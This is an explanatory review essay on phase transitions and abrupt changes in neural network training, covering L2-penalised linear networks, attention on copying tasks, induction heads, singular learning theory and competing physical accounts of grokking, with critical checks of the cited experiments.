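In 2023, the physicists Liu Ziyin and Masahito Ueda showed that linear networks with an L2 penalty have a continuous transition if they have one hidden layer and a first-order transition if they have two or more (reported in Ersoy and Wiesner, 2025, *Geometry of Learning*). A hidden layer lies between two layers of weights, so these cases correspond to L = 2 and L ≥ 3. In the chain of weights, when all the weights are small, the improvement in fit is proportional to w^L and the penalty to w². With two layers, both terms are proportional to w², so a small change in b can change which is larger and let w grow gradually from zero. With three or more, the penalty is always larger near zero,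 so the useful state has to appear some distance from zero.

Networks with several inputs and outputs can go through a series of transitions. Ladewig and colleagues show that the loss splits into a separate copy of V for each independent direction in the data, each with its own value of h. If three directions have strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, a network with two layers of weights learns them one after another as the penalty falls past those values. With three layers, the transitions occur at 0.371, 0.179 and 0.080, according to V. The split is exact only if the correlations among the inputs line up with those between inputs and outputs, and the calculation assumes unlimited data. Ladewig and colleagues expect the same pattern in less tidy data, as earlier numerical work found.

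Ersoy and Wiesner tested the effect of depth on networks with 15 sigmoid neurons in each hidden layer, so the networks were no longer linear. They raised the penalty in steps, starting each network from the final weights of the one before. With one hidden layer, the error rose smoothly and the weights moved continuously towards zero. With two hidden layers, both jumped. (The paper's abstract assigns the two orders the other way round, but its experiments agree with Ziyin and Ueda.)

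They also trained two-layer networks from fresh random weights at each penalty. These networks collapsed at a lower penalty than the stepped runs, and near that penalty some learned the task while others ended at zero. V predicts both this hysteresis and this coexistence. Neither procedure locates the transition itself, because the stepped runs stay in the useful state after it becomes metastable, and a fresh run may settle in the valley at zero even where the other valley is deeper.

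The positions of the jumps give a more exact test. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Ersoy and Wiesner slowly swept the penalty in a linear network with three layers of weights and two directions of strengths 0.8 and 0.9. The test error changed abruptly at penalties of 0.36 and 0.42. These values match the bifurcations, where the nonzero states should disappear (0.351 and 0.411), rather than the phase transitions, where the valleys are equally deep (0.295 and 0.345). The paper describes the sweep as upward in one place and downward in another, but only an upward sweep fits the calculation, because a slow downward sweep should leave the network stuck at zero for longer.

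Evidence from more realistic tasks is thinner. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, and found the final collapse and four further change points as they increased the penalty. They located these points with an algorithm that detects abrupt changes in a curve, but the algorithm can't distinguish a first-order transition from a steep crossover. Ersoy and Wiesner don't interpret the four extra points.

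### Two kinds of attention on a copying task

Unlike V, the landscape that Lavie and colleagues calculate for their copying task contains entropy. They compare two forms of attention, which both compute a score for each pair of positions in a sequence. Standard attention uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each position. Linear attention only divides the scores by the length of the sequence, so its weights can be zero or negative.

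Lavie and colleagues describe a learned pattern with two order parameters. The pooling strength measures how far the network attends equally to every position, which gives it the frequency of each symbol in the sequence but not the symbols' positions. The copying strength measures how far it attends only to the previous position, as the task requires. The landscape over these two parameters has a term from the prior, which favours weak attention, and a term from the data, which favours accurate copying and gains weight as the number of training sequences increases. A large factor multiplies the whole landscape and plays the role of N. In the experiments, this factor is 750, the sequence length of 25 times a scale factor of 30.

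#### Linear attention

The landscape for linear attention stays the same when both order parameters change sign, because the network's output weights can change sign to compensate. A magnet in zero field has the same symmetry, which leads to the same kind of transition. With few training sequences, the landscape's lowest point is at zero and the network ignores the context. For sequences of 25 symbols drawn from a vocabulary of five, the curvature in the pooling direction changes sign at about 23 training sequences, and the pooling strength grows continuously from zero beyond that number.

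The curvature at the origin in the copying direction changes sign at about 322 sequences, but no second transition follows. The pooling strength is already nonzero by then, and because the two order parameters are coupled, it acts on the copying strength in the same way that the field of 0.1 acts on m. Copying therefore replaces pooling gradually, in a crossover. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this with a toy polynomial in two variables. If no term couples the variables, each can have its own transition, but any coupling smooths out the second transition.

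#### Softmax attention

Softmax attention weights can't change sign, and because they add up to 1, the context always contributes to the output. If all the scores are equal, softmax attention pools. The amount of copying determines the amount of pooling, so copying is the only independent order parameter. Its landscape has one valley with weak copying and another with strong copying. At about 300 training sequences, the valleys become equally deep and the lowest point jumps from one to the other, which explains the sharp drop in loss. Changing one function inside the network is therefore enough to replace a continuous transition followed by a crossover with a first-order transition on the same task.

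#### The experimental checks

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory by training networks with Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, and by sampling weights from the Bayesian posterior with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. They used ten networks for each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. The measured order parameters followed the predicted curves closely for both kinds of attention. The predicted boundaries also matched the changes in loss as sequence length and vocabulary size varied.

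The position of the continuous transition is less certain than that of the jump. The theory predicts it at 23 sequences. In the paper's description of the experiments, pooling begins at about 100, but elsewhere in the paper the attention pattern becomes nonzero at around 20. The experiments tested only three sizes in this range (20, 60 and 100), too few to locate the onset precisely.

The two checks are also not fully independent, because the Langevin sampling started from the weights that Adam had found. Given enough time, the sampling would visit each valley in proportion to its probability, but a shorter run may stay in the valley where it began. The reported Adam results leave out the linear networks that became stuck in a poorer minimum. Lavie and colleagues selected runs by their loss, not by their agreement with the theory. This is reasonable for testing a prediction about the lowest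 minimum, but the results don't describe a typical run.

None of the softmax networks became stuck, which is somewhat surprising because a first-order transition should have a metastable state on each side. One possible reason is that the ridge exists in the landscape over attention patterns, while training moves through the much larger space of weights and may go around it. Without a test for hysteresis or a measurement of how the jump narrows with size, the main evidence for a first-order transition is the calculated landscape and its success in predicting where the loss drops.

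#### The limits behind the calculation

The calculation first takes the width of the network to infinity, then takes the sequence length and the assumed noise in the answers to infinity together. The experiments used a width of 10,000, which is large compared with sequences of 25 symbols. The noise must be large relative to the network's squared error for the training loss to approximate the average over all possible sequences, which restricts the theory to strongly regularised networks. The theory covers one layer with one attention unit, trained with the correct answers to one artificial task. The copying operation is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns, but adding the second layer could change the kind of transition.

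Lavie and colleagues argue that growing fluctuations should precede the pooling transition in linear attention, but that the jump in softmax attention has no such precursor and its onset is therefore "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". That conclusion is too strong for a finite network. The strong-copying valley exists before it becomes the deeper one, so a small share of posterior samples should already fall into it, and that share rises as the transition approaches. Because the exponent contains a factor of 750, the share is tiny except very near the transition, so the warning would be short. Detecting it would also require comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, rather than watching one network train.

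## Abrupt changes during training

A dynamical transition is an abrupt change during a single training run. A physicist can hold a magnet at 1,000 K until its spins settle, and the strength of its magnetisation then depends only on the temperature. A researcher can't hold training time fixed while a network settles, because stopping the run at step 50,000 also freezes the weights. A curve of accuracy against steps therefore tracks a system out of equilibrium, and each point depends on the starting weights and every step since. Steps are discrete, so the curve is strictly a set of separate points. When the learning rate is small, however, a differential equation called gradient flow closely approximates the run, and its solutions are smooth in time if the loss is smooth. A dynamical transition therefore needs an explanation that doesn't involve a singularity.

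### A smooth equation that looks like a step

Let a be the fraction of a skill that a network has learned, and suppose that it follows the logistic equation

da/dt = a(1 − a).

While a is small, it grows in proportion to its own size, and the growth slows as a approaches 1. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = 1/(1 + (1/a₀ − 1)e^(−t)).

The rise from 10% to 90% always takes 2 ln 9 = 4.39 time units. The starting value a₀ affects only the delay before the rise. For small a₀, the network reaches the halfway point after about ln(1/a₀) time units, which is 13.8 for a₀ = 10⁻⁶ and 27.6 for a₀ = 10⁻¹².

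The probability of finding a two-valley system in phase B follows the same S-curve. Adding parts to that system narrows the curve without limit, which produces a true jump, whereas the width of the rise during training never changes. A smaller starting value a₀ only lengthens the flat stretch, so the rise takes up less of a plot that shows the whole run. A logarithmic time axis also compresses late rises more than early ones. The rise covers 45% of the distance between one power of ten and the next when a₀ = 0.01, 14% when a₀ = 10⁻⁶, and 7% when a₀ = 10⁻¹², although the three rises are identical on a linear axis.

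The chain of weights from the previous section behaves this way. Without a penalty, two equal weights with product s follow ds/dt = 2s(h − s) under gradient flow, which is the logistic equation with a = s/h and a time unit of 1/(2h). Three equal weights follow ds/dt = 3s^(4/3)(h − s), which is much slower near zero. If h = 0.8 and each weight starts at 0.001, the product reaches half of h at t = 8.5 with two weights and at about t = 1,250 with three. Yet the rise from 10% to 90% of h takes about 2.7 units of t in both cases. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes a similar wait in nonlinear networks, where small starting weights keep the output near zero and multiplying many small layers weakens the gradient further.

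### Three ways to leave a plateau

In the chain, the network starts near a saddle, and the landscape doesn't change during the run. A tiny displacement in the downhill direction grows until it becomes visible. A network with several directions to learn can pass a series of saddles, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. If a two-layer linear network has directions of strengths 0.8 and 0.08, and the learned strength s starts at 10⁻⁶ in both, the loss drops at about 8.5 time units and again at about 71, with a plateau in between. *Position* (2025) likewise interprets plateaus in deep networks as delays before the next feature saturates.

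Noise can shorten the delay near a saddle by pushing the weights away from it. In the logistic equation, a push that raises *a* from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ cuts the delay from 27.6 to 6.9. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the time near saddles can still dominate training.

It is unclear how far this picture applies to large networks. Mathematicians have proved it for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that it holds throughout training, especially in deeper networks. Experiments have found several plateaus in deep networks with ReLU, a common activation function, but the theory in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers only the escape from the first saddle. For transformers, the networks behind most language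 models, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that existing results assume simplified attention and starting weights close to zero. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that in larger settings, noisy, high-dimensional effects mix with the simple sequence of saddles or replace it.

A plateau can also end because the network's current state becomes unstable. This requires something to change during the run, such as a scheduled learning rate or a slowly growing group of weights. Suppose the penalty b on the two-weight chain starts at 1.0 and falls by 0.001 per time unit. Zero becomes unstable at b = 0.8. If the network had time to settle at each value of b, s would rise continuously from zero beyond that point. During the sweep, however, s shrinks exponentially until b reaches 0.8 and then takes just as long to grow back. Without noise,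 a chain that starts at s = 0.01 returns to that value only at about b = 0.6, then climbs to about 0.2 by b = 0.585. The jump in s is late and sudden, although the underlying transition is continuous.

If the network is in a local minimum, it can escape only through noise. In the standard theory, the average wait grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier height to noise strength. Raising this ratio from 10 to 20 makes the average wait about 22,000 times as long. The waits are random, with a standard deviation about equal to their average. Escape times from a saddle vary less, because a starting displacement ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units to the logistic delay. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could restart many copies from one checkpoint on the plateau, each with a different order of examples. Widely scattered escape times would suggest a barrier, while similar times would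 suggest a saddle or a loss of stability.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language model training is the formation of induction heads. These models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An induction head is a single attention unit that makes token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position.

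*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, as the difference between the model's loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until the models had processed about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and remained constant. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The final value was similar across model sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period as the rise, when the training loss also had a small bump.

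Several checks support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. Models with one layer, which can't form induction heads, never gained much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier. In small models consisting only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The timing result is also less general than a sample of 34 models might suggest, because most of them saw the same tokens in the same order.

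Olsson and colleagues call the event a "phase change" and compare it to melting ice. But it takes place over a doubling of training time, and a logistic curve that starts at about 0.14% of its maximum also takes a doubling of time to rise from 10% to 90%. The event's duration alone is therefore no reason to look for an explanation other than smooth growth.

Later work on a simplified transformer supports a smooth explanation. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to read a list of labeled items and give the label of one of them. They prove that if all weights start at zero and each step uses the average over all possible data, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network. In their experiments only three of these mattered: one makes each label attend to its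 item, one makes the query attend to the right label, and one outputs that label. A network that could change only these three formed the induction head slightly sooner than the unrestricted network. So three numbers that follow smooth equations are enough to produce a sudden drop in loss.

For the three-number model, Muşat and colleagues also prove that the time to form an induction head grows as the square of the context length, the amount of text the network processes at once. Ordinary language models seem to behave differently. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that longer contexts reduce the number of steps needed, which they attribute to more tokens in each step and more repeated pairs of words in each text. Longer contexts also make the right token harder to find, and Muşat's task probably isolates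 that effect.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of tokens at which induction heads form:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the context length in tokens. Its predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed values, for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size did not significantly improve the fit. With C = 1,024, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 moves the predicted transition from about 2,800 steps to 780, but from 46 million tokens to 407 million. The same change makes the transition earlier on one time axis and later on the other, so a statement about when a transition occurs has to specify the unit of time.

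The apparent timing also depends on the measurement. Accuracy on repeated sequences rose after the other measures, because it counts only a model's top prediction. If the correct token moves from 50,257th to second in the model's ranking, accuracy doesn't change.

Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on texts that varied in how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred and how reliably the second token then followed it. When the second token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often the first recurred. The boundary between texts that produce induction heads and texts that don't comes from comparing finished models, and is separate from the sudden rise within a training run. Aoyama and colleagues describe this boundary with a smooth S-shaped function, so their results don't establish a discontinuity.

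Some networks pass through simpler solutions before reaching a later one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports that transformers trained on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one first gave every symbol the same probability. They then used the frequencies of single symbols in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The intermediate solution seems to delay the final one. New abilities are also not always permanent. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* cites a 2023 finding that in-context learning can fade as training continues.

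### Transitions in the Bayesian posterior

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes abrupt changes during training from Bayesian transitions, which, unlike them, have a free energy. Given n training examples, the Bayesian posterior assigns each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where L is its average loss per example. A Bayesian transition occurs when most of the probability moves from one region of weights to another as n increases. The control parameter is the amount of data rather than time, as in Lavie and colleagues' theory of copying heads.

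The calculation uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. For large n, the free energy of a region is approximately

F = nL + c log n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and c is its local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. If the weights within ε of the lowest loss fill a volume proportional to ε^c, then with n examples the posterior spreads over weights within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to n^(−c), and its negative logarithm is c log n. This term plays the part of entropy. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has c = d/2, and each direction in which the loss stays exactly flat lowers c by one half. A region with a low c is simple in the sense that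 few weights need precise values.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient 2 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 2 ln n, which gives n of about 1,460. With 1,000 examples, the simple region is 45 times as probable as the complex one, and with 2,000, the complex region is about 120 times as probable. The complex region's share of the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 1,200 and 1,710 examples, so the change is gradual. If the differences in loss and coefficient were both 100 times larger, the free energies would be equal at the same n, but the rise would take only about five examples. A sharp transition therefore requires a large difference in complexity, which is possible only in a network with many weights.

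#### The polygon experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. The weights for each input form an arrow in a plane, and the important solutions are regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network does not represent the sixth input. The hexagon represents all six inputs and has a lower loss (0.0482 against 0.0687), but its coefficient is higher (8.5 against 7) because it fixes three more numbers.

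The formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at n = 601 with a correction for the prior, and at about 445 without it. Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior, using ten datasets at each n, and found the transition between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula works for this pair of solutions, although the formula is strictly valid only for large n. Below about 400 examples, the sampled weights became hard to classify.

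Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on batches. They started 30 runs with weights close to a square to make transitions easier to see, and seven of those runs had a transition. Another 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100. The loss fell in steps between plateaus that matched known solutions. At each drop in loss, the estimated coefficient jumped up, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The estimates are rough, and some for the simplest solutions were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. They still consider the ordering correct.

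#### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Based on this evidence, Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions occurs at some amount of data. They also state that neither kind of transition implies the other. For example, the switch from pentagon to hexagon occurs in the posterior but never appeared in their training runs. Those runs used 1,000 examples, and with that many, the same formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. A barrier or a long distance between the solutions could keep SGD from moving to the hexagon.

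The hypothesis is weak. It mainly requires that complexity rise when loss falls, because the two free energies nearly always cross at some n if the new solution has a lower loss and a higher coefficient. It does not predict when a run will change. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, the Bayesian control parameter, n, stayed at 1,000 while the network went from one plateau to the next. Even with this weak requirement, their analysis was inconclusive for two of the observed transitions, which would have antecedents only at very small n.

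There is also no general theory connecting SGD to the posterior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect a preference for solutions with many flat directions, though experiments increasingly find one. Its results do not cover activation functions with corners, such as ReLU. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes an equation linking SGD to the posterior late in training, but most of these transitions happen earlier.

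#### A test in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. The network moved a mouse towards cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left with equal probability, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Regret, the gap between the network's expected reward and the best possible one, fell sharply at each change.

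As predicted, complexity rose as regret fell. Across 25 networks, the estimated coefficient averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced both transitions. With other settings, some networks skipped the middle stage. In every run the coefficient also fell gradually late in the third stage, while the behaviour and regret hardly changed. This fits the theory, because a fall in complexity at constant regret lowers the free energy, but it shows that complexity can fall as well as rise during training.

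Reinforcement learning matches the Bayesian picture more closely than the polygon experiment does in one respect, because the network generates new data at every step and n can grow with training time. Elliott and colleagues tested for the expected rise in complexity, but they did not sample the posterior at different values of n to check whether it moves between the same three behaviours. They describe the relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

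## Delayed generalization (grokking) and its competing physical explanations

Researchers disagree about what causes the delay in grokking. Three accounts from physics describe it as a first-order transition between equilibrium states, as the escape of a trapped network over a barrier, and as slow relaxation without a barrier. They predict different effects of noise, random seeds and network width, and existing experiments count against parts of each.

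### The 2022 experiments

Power and colleagues trained networks to fill in the blanks of a table. For division modulo 97, the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the half of the table it saw. It took about 1,000 times as many steps to generalize as to fit that half. During the plateau before it generalized, its accuracy on the unseen entries hardly changed. The loss on those entries rose for most of the plateau, from about step 100 to about step 100,000, before it began to fall.

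The delay depends on the amount of training data. When networks trained on a large share of the table, their accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose almost together. As the training set shrank, generalization took longer, but the time to fit the training problems stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. For the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, no network generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

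The use of weight decay and the choice of batch size both bear on the explanations. Most of the experiments used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and acts much like an L2 penalty. On the permutation task, it more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. But the division run used no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalization can begin. Some networks also generalized when every step used the whole training set, which removes the noise from choosing batches at random.

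### An equilibrium transition in the trained network

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculate a Bayesian transition rather than a dynamical one, because their theory leaves out training time. They sample the Bayesian posterior by adding noise to the gradient steps. The control parameters are the number of training examples n, the noise σ² and the number of neurons N.

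In their main model, a "student" network learns from a "teacher", a fixed formula that supplies the correct answers. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the answer depends only on z, the input's component along one hidden direction:

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with ε = −0.3.

The linear part is easy to learn, but Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part when d = 150. The order parameter is the overlap between one neuron's incoming weights and the teacher's direction. It is near 0 for a neuron that has not learned the direction and near 1 or −1 for one that has.

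The probability of an overlap Φ is proportional to exp(−d S(Φ)), so the input dimension d plays the part of the number of spins in a magnet. The shape of the landscape S depends on a single combination of the settings,

u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN),

where σₐ² sets the typical size of the output weights. More data, less noise or fewer neurons all raise u. The theory has three phases:

- **Below the critical u,** the lowest valley is at zero overlap and no neuron aligns with the teacher.
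- **From the critical u, about 30.2 when ε = −0.3,** valleys near 1 and −1 are as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons align and others do not.
- **At still higher u,** the valley at zero is no longer among the deepest and practically every neuron aligns.

The mixed phase covers a range of u because the remaining error pulls neurons into alignment, and each neuron that aligns reduces that error and so weakens the pull on the others. Similarly, when vapour condenses in a closed container, the pressure drops, which limits further condensation. A single neuron's overlap can therefore jump while the error of the whole network only starts to decline. In a second model, which learns addition modulo 401, the mixed phase runs from a noise of 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% over that range.

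For the first model, Rubin and colleagues used 3,000 examples, 150 input dimensions and 700 neurons, so u = 30.2 corresponds to a noise level of σ² = 0.18. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The cubic part of the answer began to appear near that noise level, more sharply in the larger systems. The transition's location is only approximate because they tested five noise levels spaced 0.05 apart. The sharpening with size is better evidence of a phase transition than most grokking studies offer.

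The link to grokking is weaker. To make the calculation tractable, Rubin and colleagues replace the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes any gap between training and test performance, so the theory includes neither a network that memorizes its training data nor a delay before generalization. The modular calculation also assumes that the network trains on the whole table.

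To fill the gap, they simulated 50 networks on only 600 examples, with ε = −1.2. Narrowing the networks from 2,800 neurons to 700 raised u from about 3.8 to 15, and two new valleys appeared in the measured landscape. During 7 million epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the test loss of the narrowest networks fell sharply after a long plateau. The transition and the delay occur in the same networks, but the simulation doesn't establish that one causes the other, and the theory has no formula for the length of the delay.

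### Escape from a trap

Ersoy and Wiesner propose that grokking is the escape from the kind of metastable state that an L2 penalty creates in deep linear networks. For a barrier of height ΔE, the exponential law for the average wait τ is

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T.

The effective temperature T is taken to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, because larger steps and smaller batches both make training noisier.

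They used the network from their penalty sweep, which has 170 weights and learns two features with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. To trap it, they first trained it under a penalty just strong enough to eliminate the weaker feature (0.361) or both features (0.43). They then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and continued training. They ran each experiment with 50 seeds.

| Starting state | Time to learn both features |
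|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Stronger feature only | About 5,500 epochs |
| Neither feature | Over 10,000 epochs, including more than 7,000 for the first |

To test the escape formula, Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they used only five learning rates and a single batch size of 64, so the predicted dependence on batch size is untested. A delay simply proportional to one over the learning rate would still give an R² of about 0.91 at these five values, so the data favour the exponential law less strongly than 0.991 suggests.

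#### The penalty and the barrier

The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner compute from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in a space of 170 weights. But their correction for those directions is proportional to the temperature, so dividing it by the temperature, as the escape formula does, leaves a constant that moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A likelier source of error is the temperature scale, which depends on an estimate of the gradient noise summed over all the weights.

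The main text and appendix give the penalty in the trapping experiments as 0.32, but the plot's caption gives 0.03. The intended value is probably 0.32, because it recurs throughout the description of the method. But 0.32 is above the weaker feature's transition at 0.295, so the state without that feature has the lower loss. That state is therefore not metastable, and a network that learned the feature would be more likely to lose it again. At 0.32, the loss function gives a barrier of 0.028 to learning the feature and only 0.009 to losing it.

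At a penalty of 0.03, the state with both features is deeper, as the argument requires, but the barrier is only about 0.00002. Neither penalty produces a barrier of 0.003, so the comparison between measured and computed barriers can't support the theory as it stands.

#### What deliberate trapping can establish

The experiments show that the starting state alone can lengthen the wait from 10 epochs to thousands, and that the eventual change can be abrupt. They don't establish that ordinary grokking works this way. Grokking networks start from random weights, and the randomly started network in this experiment wasn't delayed. Researchers would still have to show that ordinary training leads a network into such a trap. The trapped network also performs poorly on its training data, whereas the network in the division experiment had answered nearly all its training problems correctly.

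Ersoy and Wiesner address the last difference with another experiment, which used 25 training examples and a much weaker penalty of 0.0025. Training error levelled off with test error well above it, and after about 1,500 epochs the test error fell sharply towards the training error. This looks much more like grokking, but noise may not be the cause. They list a batch size of 64, so a normal batch would contain all 25 examples and there would be no batch noise.

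The barrier is also almost absent at such a weak penalty. For a feature of strength 0.8, three equal weights that start at 0.01 are already past the ridge, and at the learning rate of 0.1 used here, they would grow without any noise in about 1,500 steps. The starting value of 0.01 is only an illustration, but it makes slow growth from small weights a plausible alternative explanation. Ersoy and Wiesner call their mechanism a candidate and suggest that "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena.

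### Slow relaxation without a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked directly for a barrier. They used a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67, with half of each table as training data. They treated training loss as energy and defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. They reasoned that if grokking required a first-order transition, entropy should dip between the memorizing and generalizing states.

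Ordinary sampling would rarely visit the unusual states, so Zhang and colleagues used Wang-Landau molecular dynamics. This method divides the combinations of training loss and test accuracy into bins and keeps a running estimate of each bin's entropy. Every visit to a bin raises its estimate, and the simulation pushes the weights towards bins with lower estimates. Once it visits all the bins about equally often, the differences between the estimates match the true differences in entropy. Sampling the addition task took 60 million epochs, or roughly 6,000 hours of GPU time by their figures.

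Zhang and colleagues found no dip on either of the two tasks that the network could learn. At low training loss, the states with the most entropy generalize well, and the test accuracy of these equilibrium states changes continuously as the loss falls. Ordinary training first reaches memorizing states, which have much less entropy, and only later approaches equilibrium. They compare this to a liquid that cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves, solidifies into a disordered glass, and then relaxes very slowly. The rapid fall in training loss corresponds to the cooling, and the network relaxes slowly afterward because the gradients are tiny once it fits the training data.

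Two further experiments support the idea that the delay depends on the route training takes. When Zhang and colleagues held the overall size of the weights fixed at 30, training stayed close to equilibrium and the delay largely disappeared. They also built an optimizer, WanD, that applies a similar sampling method to the training loss alone. With WanD, the network generalized after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the size of the weights grew to about 175, so generalization doesn't require small weights. This result is still compatible with Ersoy and Wiesner's explanation, because WanD's added noise could also help a network cross a barrier.

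Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, but their evidence does not settle the question. Their landscape shows only two quantities, so states that are neighbours in it may be far apart, or separated by a barrier, in the full space of weights. Relaxation in real glass involves crossing many small barriers, so the glass analogy is compatible with barriers that a two-quantity landscape would miss. The landscape also leaves out weight decay, which they used in their delayed training runs and which creates the barrier in Ersoy and Wiesner's network.

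The continuous change in test accuracy doesn't rule out a first-order transition either. Boiling is a first-order transition in temperature, yet the fraction of water that has turned to steam rises continuously with the energy added. Training loss corresponds to energy in this mapping, so a mixed phase like the one Rubin and colleagues describe could produce a continuous curve. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Rubin's group used different networks and data, which could explain the disagreement.

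### Where the predictions conflict

The three papers don't state a prediction on every point, so some entries below are consequences of the theories that their authors leave unstated.

| | Rubin and colleagues | Ersoy and Wiesner | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | None once networks reach equilibrium | Yes, until noise frees the network | Depends on how fast the loss fell, without a second valley |
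| Seeds | Similar share of aligned neurons in every large network | Escape times that vary about as much as their average | Delays vary, with no stated distribution |
| Width | Narrower networks reach the transition with less data | Longer waits in wider networks, if extra directions raise the barrier | No stated effect |
| Noise | Less noise favours alignment | More noise shortens the wait exponentially | More noise shortens the delay |

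The opposite effects of noise in the table are compatible, since noise can make a state less favourable and still help a network reach it sooner. Hysteresis distinguishes the accounts more clearly, but Ersoy and Wiesner have demonstrated it only by changing the penalty in networks they deliberately trapped. None of these studies swept the amount of data or the penalty up and down in a network that groks from a random start.

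#### Noise and learning rate

The clearest evidence against batch noise as a general cause comes from Zhang and colleagues' own training runs, in which the networks grokked even though every step used the whole training set. The division run also had no weight decay, so an L2 penalty can't have created a barrier in it. The kind of escape Ersoy and Wiesner describe may occur in some networks, but it can't explain all grokking.

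A rival account involves no barrier and implies that the delay depends much less strongly on the learning rate. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that memorizing solutions have larger weights than generalizing ones, and that the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink them. The delay is then inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, so halving the learning rate doubles the delay. Under the escape formula, halving the learning rate doubles the exponent instead, so if τ₀ is one step, a delay of 10,000 steps becomes 100 million. In 293 runs, Truong and colleagues found that the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate (R² = 0.92). But their law gives an infinite delay without weight decay, which the division run contradicts.

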